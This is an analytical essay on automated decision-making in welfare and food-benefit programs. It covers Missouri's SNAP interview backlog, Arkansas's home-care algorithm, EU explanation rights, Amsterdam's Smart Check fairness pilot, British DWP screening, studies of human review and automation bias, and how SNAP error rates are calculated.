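Suppose N = 100 new applicants arrive each day, staff can complete S = 200 successful interviews a day, and a share r = 40% of recipients leave the program before their next renewal. Renewals take up 120 of the interviews, leaving 80 for new applicants, so the program loses 20 applicants a day. If the state makes everyone renew twice as often, r falls to 25% and the loss rises to 50 a day.

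The formula does not include how long people are willing to stay on hold. An applicant who holds longer improves her own chances, but somebody else drops out instead. Advice to keep trying can therefore help the cook without reducing the number of wrongful refusals.

Missouri had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to answer calls promptly. Daw and colleagues calculate that the state could get the same result with its existing staff by renewing benefits once a year instead of every six months, or by shortening each call by 75%. The call records did not show who had called back, so the redial rates are assumptions. The model is therefore better for comparing options than for predicting exact waits.

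In August 2026 the Eighth Circuit upheld the finding that Missouri had violated the due process rights of Holmes and another applicant, Denise Davis. The state argued that they could have had a hearing after the refusal. The judges replied that a later hearing is not enough when the benefit pays for essential food. This extends *Goldberg*'s reasoning from people already on benefits to people applying. The ruling called only for real access to the interview that the state itself demanded, not for a new safeguard.

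### Reasons nobody could give

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid should get. The state then switched to an algorithm that used about 60 descriptions, symptoms and ailments to sort people into categories, each with a set number of hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that the program served more than 7,000 people and that a federal judge found the state had not given them adequate notice of the change.

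Seven people with disabilities sued in state court. They had lost an average of 43% of their care, and some went without meals or sat in their own waste, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017). Their lawyers said the officials who chose the algorithm behind the cuts did not understand it well enough to explain it. Kevin De Liban, one of the lawyers, said this went on for more than a year and a half.

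A claimant can dispute a specific finding, such as that she is able to feed herself, but to dispute a category label she needs somebody to tell her which answers put her in that category. If the reviewer hearing her appeal doesn't know either, the reviewer has no basis for changing the result.

The state's courts stopped the algorithm for a different reason. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in favor of the seven plaintiffs. In May 2018, a trial judge barred the algorithm because the department had not given the public the notice that state law requires for a new rule. The department used an emergency rule to bring the algorithm back, and a week after his ruling the judge held the department in contempt (Davis, *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*). The Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding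 (Arkansas Online, *Justices overturn contempt of court*). The plaintiffs won on notice, but the rulings did not settle how much care anyone needed.

The department had reasons to use a formula. Federal Medicaid officials told it they would not approve a return to nurses' discretion, which they considered subjective (Arkansas Online's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*). Two people with the same needs should get the same hours, and outsiders can check a published formula more easily than a nurse's judgment. Arkansas lost this second advantage by not properly publishing the formula or training anyone to explain it.

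Even a clear reason may not legally justify the decision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built software to check for this. A language model translated California's SNAP rules into formal logic, and a second program tested whether the reason given in each of 50 disputed cases could support the outcome. The researchers created faulty notices by reversing the outcomes and keeping the reasons. The software classified about 98% of the cases correctly, but because the faults were artificial, this result does not measure how many real notices are defective.

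An agency could use such a tool to catch some bad letters before mailing them, but it would not catch bad data. In one case, a county ended a single person's benefits because an income of $2,678 exceeded the limit of $2,082. The software accepted that reason, and would have accepted it even if the file had contained someone else's wages.

### European rights

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organizations may make them only with the person's explicit consent, when a contract requires them, or when a law authorizes them and provides safeguards. Benefits agencies usually rely on the last exception, so the protection depends on the safeguards that national legislators write.

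Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organization could avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in a case about a loan refused because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could cover a fraud score that caseworkers nearly always follow, although the case did not concern benefits.

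In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in an Austrian credit-scoring case that people are entitled to a clear explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated decision. Providing a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that the company could tell the person how different data would have changed the outcome, which is the information a person would need to find a mistake in their file.

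The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The authority must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. A delay would probably also affect the right to an explanation, which is in a separate chapter but depends on those rules to determine which systems are high-risk. The right would probably not have covered Robodebt, which did not use AI.

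The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records from several government bodies to pick out people for fraud investigations. The government did not tell people when the system flagged them, so they did not know there was anything to contest. It also kept the risk model secret so that nobody could adapt their behavior to it. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but it struck down the legislation behind SyRI for violating the right to private life, largely because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

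If an agency reveals the patterns its investigators look for, such as several claims from one address, people may use that information to avoid detection. That risk is a poor reason to hide how the agency calculates income, because claimants are supposed to know the conditions for a benefit and meet them.

### Explanations and evidence

Suppose the state tells the cook that her income was $2,900 in March. She understands the reason but can't refute it until she sees the wage record and finds a colleague's pay in it. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that rules on algorithms focus on explaining decisions and neglect the evidence people need to challenge them.

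Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in fields including benefits, hiring and credit. The people affected succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases in which they got at least some access to the evidence, and in one of the 11 in which they got none. Stewart attributes most of that gap to selection, as people with strong cases are more likely to obtain records. The coding may also have widened the gap, because Stewart coded all the cases alone and counted access as partial if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with a good case can often do without access.

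The practical proposal is to let people rerun a decision with different inputs and see whether the result changes. The cook could replace the $2,900 with the total on her payslips, and if the system then approved her, she would know to dispute that figure. This would be inexpensive with a fixed-rule engine. With a risk score, it could show dishonest claimants which details to change, so an agency might allow only the claimant's lawyer or adviser to run the test. Rerunning the calculation would not expose a bad rule, however, because a rule that averages income produces the same wrong debt every time.

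A person also needs an appeal process that will consider their evidence. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults with almost no income. People had to apply online, and the agency checked their bank accounts automatically. A deposit could count as income even if it was a loan or help from a relative, and applicants had little opportunity on appeal to prove that it wasn't income. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria struck down parts of these rules, and the government has appealed.

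### Few people appeal

Michigan's fraud cases show unusually well how many mistakes appeals catch, because the agency later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. Appeals had resolved only about 7% of the cases, and the agency reversed nearly 70% of the rest. More than 40,000 fraud findings that the state could not support had stood because the accused did not appeal, often because they never learned of the accusation.

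People who do appeal often win. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide public health coverage, mainly to older Americans. KFF, a health policy research group, found that patients and doctors appealed about 12% of these insurers' refusals to approve care in advance in 2023, and that the insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the refusals they appealed.

The success rate of appeals can't be applied to everyone who was refused, because people who appeal are not typical. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 appeal and 60 win. The other 900 refusals could all be correct, if everyone who was wrongly refused appealed, or they could all be wrong. The appeals alone are consistent with anywhere from 60 to 960 wrongful refusals.

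Agencies sometimes mistakenly treat a low number of appeals as a sign that their decisions are sound. Illness, fear and confusing letters also keep people from appealing, and those problems are common among people with valid claims. To find out how many unappealed decisions were wrong, an agency would have to recheck a random sample of them. Mashaw reached a similar conclusion from his study of disability benefits. As Daw and colleagues summarize it, appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors, so fairness depends on managing the whole system well.

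### Correcting the mistake for everyone

The table compares what clear reasons, access to evidence and a system-wide audit would probably have achieved in three of the failures.

| Failure | Clear reasons | Records and rules | An audit of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged wages in Michigan and Australia | Help people who notice that the average is wrong | Help more people prove it | Finds averaging in every file |
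| Home-care hours in Arkansas | Staff had none to give | Show which answers reduced the hours | Finds cuts for people whose health has not improved |
| Missed interviews in Missouri | No help, since applicants knew the reason | Little help | Links refusals to overloaded phone lines |

Audits find the most errors, but they are too slow for the cook, who needs groceries this week. They also achieve nothing unless someone has to act on them. Australia's government, for example, kept averaging incomes after its own lawyers had objected. An individual appeal is faster and ends in a decision that the agency must obey, but it applies to only one person.

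When the plaintiffs' lawyers gave Missouri the names of just over three dozen people who could not get an interview, the state promptly interviewed them all. It also interviewed the plaintiffs, then argued that their claims no longer mattered. The judges rejected that argument because nothing stopped the same thing from happening again. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI systems, lists concessions like these among the tactics used, along with denying the harm, avoiding scrutiny and restricting people's ability to complain.

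In 2025 the district judge ordered the state to keep waits under 20 minutes for 90% of callers and to reject no more than 20% of applications for missed interviews. He also ordered it to stop refusing people who had made reasonable attempts to complete the interview, such as calling twice and holding for more than 15 minutes each time. Most of the order could have been written into the software, which already logged the calls.

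The Eighth Circuit found that Missouri had violated Holmes's and Davis's rights, but it canceled the injunction in the same ruling. It held that private people cannot sue to enforce the parts of the SNAP law at issue, and that the advocacy group Empower Missouri had no standing to bring the case. The state had complained that the lower court treated three people's claims as a class action without following the class-action rules. At the hearing, one judge had suggested a narrow order, with penalties if the state disobeyed it (Courthouse News Service's *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit*). Such an order keeps judges from running a state agency, but it leaves everyone who did not sue dependent on the state's goodwill.

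A federal judge ruled in May 2026 against Alaska residents who sued to force the state to process SNAP applications on time (Stone, 2026, *Federal judge sides with state in Alaskans’ lawsuit over SNAP delays*). Missouri approved fewer applicants that fall although more people applied (Cunningham, 2026, *As holidays approach, more Missourians are applying for SNAP*). Advocates there suspect that added paperwork is keeping out eligible people, but stricter eligibility rules could also explain some of the drop.

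An agency can correct a mistake for everyone it affected without a court order. When someone wins an appeal, the agency could record why the decision was wrong, search for other cases that relied on the same record or rule, and reopen them without waiting for those people to appeal. If the Australian government had done this when a tribunal first rejected a debt calculated by averaging income, it would have found tens of thousands more.

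## Do advance testing and human review prevent wrongful decisions?

Few people appeal, so an agency does better to catch its mistakes before it acts on them. Agencies that adopt screening software usually promise to test it in advance and have a person check its output. Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model shows how much testing can find. Experiments on human review, including the trial in Colorado's unemployment office, give some idea of what mistakes reviewers catch.

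### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews the application and can refer it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to replace the caseworkers' initial review. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find mistakes in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It gave its code and test results to journalists, whose investigation appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

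The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and let staff see what had raised the score. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postal codes that can stand in for ethnicity.

The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates that advises the city, did not. The Council persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

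The city then ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and staff reinvestigated the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Leaving nationality out of the model had not prevented this disparity, presumably because other features varied with it. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

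To correct the model, the city reweighted the past cases used in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and more to those whose files had been fine, and it did the opposite for Western applicants. This weakened the link the model had learned between features common among non-Western applicants and files that deserved investigation. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups nearly disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

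In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The bias had reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than foreigners. Lighthouse Reports also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, a bias the city had not checked for.

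The model flagged too many people because the city had trained it on files that somebody already found suspicious. More than half of those cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have fixed the problem by raising the cut-off score.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may account for part of it. Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 100 people. A 22% gap would mean 55 women and 45 men, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting such a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the city would have needed nearly 800 wrongly flagged people, about half as many as applied during the pilot. So a city can't easily prove that a model is unbiased without first wrongly investigating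 many people.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, admitted that the team could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. He wanted another 12 months to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023 and later said that he could not have justified a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

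Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose own bias the city's test had revealed. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that returning to the old process was also a decision, since that process "has characteristics like bias". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

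The testing protected people. The trial on old applications exposed the bias against migrants without harming them, and the live pilot led the city to drop a tool that had looked ready. But the corrected model had passed its tests on old applications, so an agency that skipped the live pilot would have put it into full use. The tests measured needless investigations, which don't always lead to wrongful decisions. To find out whether investigators wrongly refused people, the city would have had to recheck the refusals. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for the model in the Dutch government's algorithm register, now lists the tool as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at picking out suspect applications.

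### Why a model cannot be fair by every measure

Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of a fair model. Lighthouse Reports worked out four of them for Amsterdam's original model, before the correction.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
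| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. A flagged Dutch applicant could correctly complain that flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often, while a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application could correctly complain that she was much more likely to be flagged.

The measures give different results because the two groups had different base rates. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications in the data deserved investigation, compared with 60% of the non-Dutch ones. To see why this matters in a simpler case, suppose a screen catches 80% of faulty applications in each of two groups, and half of its flags in each group are wrong.

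| Per 1,000 applications | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications | 100 | 200 |
| Faulty applications flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Sound applications flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Share of sound applications flagged | 8.9% | 20% |

The screen is equally good at catching faulty applications in both groups, and a flag is equally reliable in both, but people in Group B whose applications have nothing wrong are more than twice as likely to be flagged. The agency could lower Group B's risk of a false flag to 8.9% by clearing 89 of those flags. Then 31% of the flags in Group B would be wrong, compared with 50% in Group A, and people in Group A would have grounds to complain.

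In general, if b is the base rate, d the false discovery rate and c the share of faulty applications that the screen catches, then

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × d/(1 − d) × c

If the share of cases that should be flagged differs between two groups, a screen can't have the same detection rate, false positive rate and share of correct flags for both, unless it makes no false flags or catches nothing. Better programming can't remove this conflict. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), which concerned scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend.

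A more accurate model can narrow several gaps between groups at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the tradeoff in arguing that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The tradeoff did occur in Amsterdam, where flags on non-Dutch applicants were already less likely to be false (a lower false discovery rate). Removing false flags on them spread wrongful investigations more evenly but widened the gap in how reliable the flags were.

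Amsterdam chose to equalize the share of each group that was wrongly flagged because it worried most about the harm of needless investigations. That is sensible if an investigation means a home visit. If a flag only led to a request for one payslip, the city might have cared more about whether its flags were reliable. The choice therefore depends on what the agency does after a flag, and data scientists have no special authority to make it.

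The base rates may be wrong. Amsterdam's came from past investigations, and the city admitted that staff had used subjective judgment in choosing which files to investigate. If they had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the 60% would be too high, and a model that matched it would reproduce that bias. Staff could measure how much of the difference is real by checking a random sample of applications without knowing the applicants' nationality.

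### Tests in Rotterdam and Britain

Many agencies do much less testing than Amsterdam did. Rotterdam scored welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021 and investigated those with the highest scores, according to the web project *rotterdam risk score*. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes a system that scored people on private matters such as their mental health history and relationships. The journalists found that the model was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. The city told them it had never run code to test for such bias.

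Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tests the model it uses to screen requests for Universal Credit advances, and has begun to publish the results. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people on low incomes, and new claimants can request an advance on their first payment. The model refers risky requests to an employee, who approves or refuses each one. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that the model finds fraud about three times as effectively as random selection. When the employee approves a referred request, the median claimant gets the money a day later than usual.

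The department compared how often the model referred people from different groups and how often those referrals were right, meaning that the employee refused the advance. A figure of 2 means the outcome was twice as likely as in the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
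| People aged 55 to 65 | People aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model was plainly inaccurate for older claimants, and DWP promised to retrain it. Fairness measures gave conflicting results for foreign nationals. Referrals were about as reliable for them as for British claimants, but honest foreign nationals were more likely to be referred than honest British claimants.

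The department counts a result as good if both figures move in the same direction, and it gave the results for couples as an example. This is a weak test because it can miss a higher rate of wrongful referrals. If 60 of every 100 referrals of single claimants are wrong, about 90 of every 100 referrals of couples are. The model would then wrongly refer couples about 25% more often than single claimants, even though it refers couples less often overall.

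DWP could test only one characteristic protected by British equality law, age, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional questions on topics such as ethnicity. Amnesty International told Parliament that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

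The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into the matter and took no further action. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that classified information from the department satisfied the IMA that nationality is not a factor in the model. Nationality was not a factor in Amsterdam's model either. EU citizens might still do better than the figure for all foreign nationals suggests, but DWP has not published separate figures for them.

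A one-day delay is a small harm, so these gaps matter less than they would if the model led straight to a suspension. They would matter more in a system that selects existing claims for full reviews. The department is now testing such a system, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

DWP's measure of a correct referral also depends on its staff's decisions, so the test of the software is only as good as their review. If employees refuse foreigners' requests too readily, the referrals look accurate and the model passes the test.

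### What do human reviewers catch?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A caseworker who opens the restaurant cook's file and sees the label "high risk: unreported income" may read an ordinary gap between two payslips as a sign of hidden work, or may agree with the label because 30 more files are waiting. Reviewers may also fail to look for problems the software has not flagged, such as a missing deduction that a household qualifies for.

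The best measurements of how wrong automated advice affects human decisions come from medicine. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's *Automation bias: a systematic review* (2012) pooled studies of software that advises doctors and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Caseworkers may differ from doctors, and most have less time for each case.

In three Dutch experiments reported by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The last experiment included more than 1,300 civil servants. In the second, people were more likely to follow advice that fitted stereotypes about the person concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers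 suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then recent, had made them more careful.

That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a caseworker who trusts software as much as a human expert will still accept many wrong flags. In the earlier example, the screen flagged 1,800 wrong claims and 4,900 correct ones, and reviewers had to clear 93% of the false flags before the agency could justify cutting people off. If they clear only 60% of the false flags and mistakenly clear 5% of the true ones, 1,960 false flags and 1,710 true ones remain, so more than half of the cut-offs are wrong even after human review. In Michigan, nearly half of the fraud findings that staff had helped to make did not survive review.

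Agencies can design the work to make reviewers more independent. Amsterdam had one employee check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigate it and a third decide, and it gave staff instructions and training to prevent automation bias. DWP does not tell its reviewers that a model sent them a case, and it mixes in randomly chosen requests. Reviewers can't defer to a score they never see, but they can still guess that most of their cases were selected for a reason.

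### The argument that oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight. They don't reliably tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice, and explanations or training have not consistently fixed this.

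He thinks the policies therefore do harm as well as failing to help. Once a rule requires a human to make the final decision, an agency can adopt an otherwise indefensible tool on the ground that it only advises. When the tool errs, the agency and the vendor can both blame the caseworker who approved the result. Legislators may also stop asking whether the agency should use the tool at all.

Green proposes that the agency justify the tool before adopting it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case and decide whether to approve it.

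People sometimes catch an automated tool's mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline where a technical fault had made a risk-scoring tool show wrong scores for some calls. They report that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information about the family, which probably matters, because a reviewer who sees only the flag and the record that caused it has nothing to check them against.

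A second reply is that having no rule requiring human review may be worse. An agency might then let the software decide alone, as Michigan did, and the claimant would lose the one person who could listen to an explanation. Green could answer that he doesn't want to remove reviewers, only to stop treating their presence as proof of safety. That answer seems right, and it makes the disagreement mostly about the evidence on how well review works in a given office with a given tool.

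Green's own remedy also has limits. Amsterdam did more than most governments to justify its model in advance, but the city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and the welfare recipients who were consulted had already objected. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. Green's proposal would have required a vote, but a vote in early 2023 would still have relied on the tests that made the model look fair.

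### The Colorado trial

Magesh and colleagues ran a trial in Colorado's unemployment office that compared people working on the same cases with and without an assistant that drafts questions. Adjudicators could edit, delete or add to the assistant's questions. Good questions can settle a case in one round, while poor ones can delay it or lead to a wrong decision.

The researchers used 200 past claims from workers who had quit their jobs. They gave each claim to four of the eight adjudicators, two who had the tool that week and two who did not. This produced 788 drafts. Six people, mostly from the state's quality assurance team, compared drafts for the same claim in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. They also compared the trial drafts with the questions the state had originally sent and with drafts the model had written alone.

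| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Model alone against the questions originally sent | Reviewers preferred the model 54% of the time and the original 31% |
| Unaided adjudicators in the trial against the questions originally sent | Reviewers preferred the trial draft 56% of the time and the original 26% |
| Adjudicators with the tool against adjudicators without it | No clear difference |
| Adjudicators with the tool against the model alone | Reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts |

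If the state had made only the comparison in the first row, it could have concluded that the tool would improve its work. That row rests on just 90 comparisons, so its result could be chance. A bigger problem, shown in the second row, is that the adjudicators also beat the old questions without the software. They may have been better than average, had more time than they would with a real backlog, or taken more care because they knew they were being studied. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed that improvement to the software.

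The tool saved an average of four seconds a draft, which could easily be chance. It seemed to speed up some cases that were already quick, while on harder ones the adjudicators used the time they had gained for editing. They also asked more questions with the tool, 4.3 on average instead of 3.8, which means a little more work for the people who answer them. Six of the eight adjudicators still said they would use it regularly.

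The tool may have helped weaker adjudicators. Two adjudicators reported that it often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers rated these adjudicators' drafts well below their colleagues' without the tool, but the gap disappeared with it. That would matter to claimants, whose cases should not depend on which adjudicator handles them. But the group contains only two people, and the researchers selected them based on answers they gave after using the tool, so another trial would need to confirm the effect.

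Magesh and colleagues found little sign of automation bias. Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, almost never discarded it, and usually improved it. This is encouraging, but it is evidence only about editing, and the researchers did not test whether adjudicators would notice a deliberately misleading draft. Improving a list of questions is also easier than rejecting an accusation, because an editor can fix part of a draft, while a reviewer who clears a flag must decide that the system was wrong and may have to answer for that decision later.

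The trial tested how the assistant drafted questions, not how claims were decided, so it can't show whether the assistant would lead to more or fewer wrongful denials. The assistant ran on small open models, eight-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. A current model would probably write better drafts, but adjudicators might check them less carefully, because people have less reason to look closely at a tool that is nearly always right.

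An agency could measure how often reviewers catch false flags by planting test cases among their files. Suppose it adds plausible flags to 200 claims it has verified as correct and sends them to reviewers along with real flags. If the reviewers clear 120, they catch 60% of false flags, and the agency can use that rate to estimate what share of its cut-offs would be wrong. It should also plant claims it knows to be faulty, or a reviewer who clears everything would get a perfect score. No claimant would lose money, provided the agency stopped each planted case before a decision took effect.

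## What do AI tools do in benefits offices now, and which errors are they built to find?

American states are buying AI tools for SNAP largely to lower their payment error rates. From October 2027, a state's rate will determine how much it pays toward the food benefits themselves, which the federal government has always paid in full. The rate covers mistakes in the benefits that states pay out but not wrongful refusals, so a tool can lower it and still miss the mistakes that leave people without groceries.

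### How USDA calculates the payment error rate

Every month, each state randomly selects some of the households it is paying. Reviewers reopen about 50,000 files a year nationwide and work out what each household should have received, often by interviewing the household again and calling employers or landlords. USDA staff recheck some of the files, and the department extrapolates the results to the whole caseload.

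*Food Insecurity, SNAP Program Integrity, and the Need for Evidence-Based Oversight* (Plata-Nino, 2026), an anti-hunger group's testimony to Congress, gives the example of a state that issues $10 million in benefits in a month. The state pays $200,000 to households that don't qualify, overpays eligible households by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. Its payment error rate is 6%, because the rate adds underpayments to overpayments. If the state also refused 1,000 households that should have received $300 each, those households would go without $300,000 in benefits, but the rate would still be 6%.

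USDA (2026) reported a national SNAP payment error rate of 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, for fiscal 2025 and said it showed "significant waste". The rate combines 9.28% in overpayments and 1.33% in underpayments, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*. About $1.3 billion of the total is therefore money that eligible households should have received and didn't.

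Some of the money counted as payment errors is not misspent. In 2022 USDA began counting certain paperwork faults as payment errors even when the household qualified and received the right amount. In one of Plata-Nino's examples, a case counts as an error because the landlord's form gives the rent, name and address but no phone number. The national payment error rate rose from 7.36% in 2019 to 11.54% in 2022, but it is unclear how much of the increase came from the new rule, because many offices had also lost experienced staff.

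### What the 44% figure measures

USDA has a separate measure, the case and procedural error rate (CAPER), for households that a state refused, cut off or suspended. The rate was 44.5% in fiscal 2023. Magesh and colleagues cite the claim that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect, and this rate is the federal source of that claim. But the rate also counts correct decisions that the state made late or explained badly, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*.

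| Fault, fiscal 2023 | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The decision itself was wrong | 17% |
| The notice was inaccurate | 18% |
| The notice was not specific, clear or understandable | 15% |
| The state acted late | 13% |
| The state sent no notice | 7% |

A case can have several faults, so the rows don't add up to 44.5%. If an office refused 30 of every 100 applicants, about 13 of those refusals would have some fault, and about five of the 13 would be wrong decisions. The faults in the other eight or so still matter, because a person who gets no notice, or one she can't understand, is unlikely to appeal.

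The Food Research & Action Center (2026), Plata-Nino's employer, counts the whole rate as eligible people wrongly refused or cut off, which overstates their number more than twofold. State rates are even harder to interpret. Georgia's was 82.3% in fiscal 2024, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). One badly worded form letter could push a state's rate that high without changing who gets benefits.

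The 17% also leaves out applicants who can't get through to a caseworker for the required interview, because the state records their cases as proper refusals for a missed interview. Missouri's rate in fiscal 2024 was 22.2%, about half the national figure, even though its overloaded phone lines kept many applicants from their interviews.

A high CAPER costs a state little. USDA requires a corrective plan from states above the national average, but in 2018 Congress ended the bonuses for doing well on it.

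### What the 2025 law makes states pay

The 2025 One Big Beautiful Bill Act ties each state's share of SNAP benefit costs to its payment error rate. The last column gives Michigan's approximate yearly cost in each error-rate band, based on a projection in the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Cost to Michigan |
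|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $152 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $304 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $456 million |

Michigan's payment error rate in fiscal 2024 was 9.53%. Eliminating about $47 million in errors a year would bring the rate just below 8% and save the state $152 million. Cutting the rate only to 8.1% would save nothing, and a rise to 10% would cost the state another $152 million.

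Blake cites an estimate by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, that 35 states could have to contribute at fiscal 2025 rates. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, find that chance alone will move states' shares considerably from year to year. The 50,000 reviewed files average fewer than 1,000 per state. Colorado's 2024 rate was 0.03 percentage points below the top band, and crossing that line would have raised its projected bill from $130 million to $195 million.

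A state's first payments, in fiscal 2028, depend on its error rate for either 2025 or 2026, whichever it chooses. Payments in 2029 depend on the 2026 rate, and payments in 2030 depend on the 2027 rate. States with rates of about 13.33% or more in 2025 or 2026 can delay paying by a year or two. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, so a tool that a state starts using now can't reduce its payments before fiscal 2030.

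There is a reasonable case for making states pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits. When the federal government paid for all the benefits, a state lost little by overpaying, and the national payment error rate is now well above the 6% to 7% of the years just before the pandemic. *SNAP's New Cost Share Requirement Is a Blunt but Necessary Tool* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank AEI, puts the states' total bill at nearly $11 billion if they don't lower their error rates, which should give governors a reason to reduce them.

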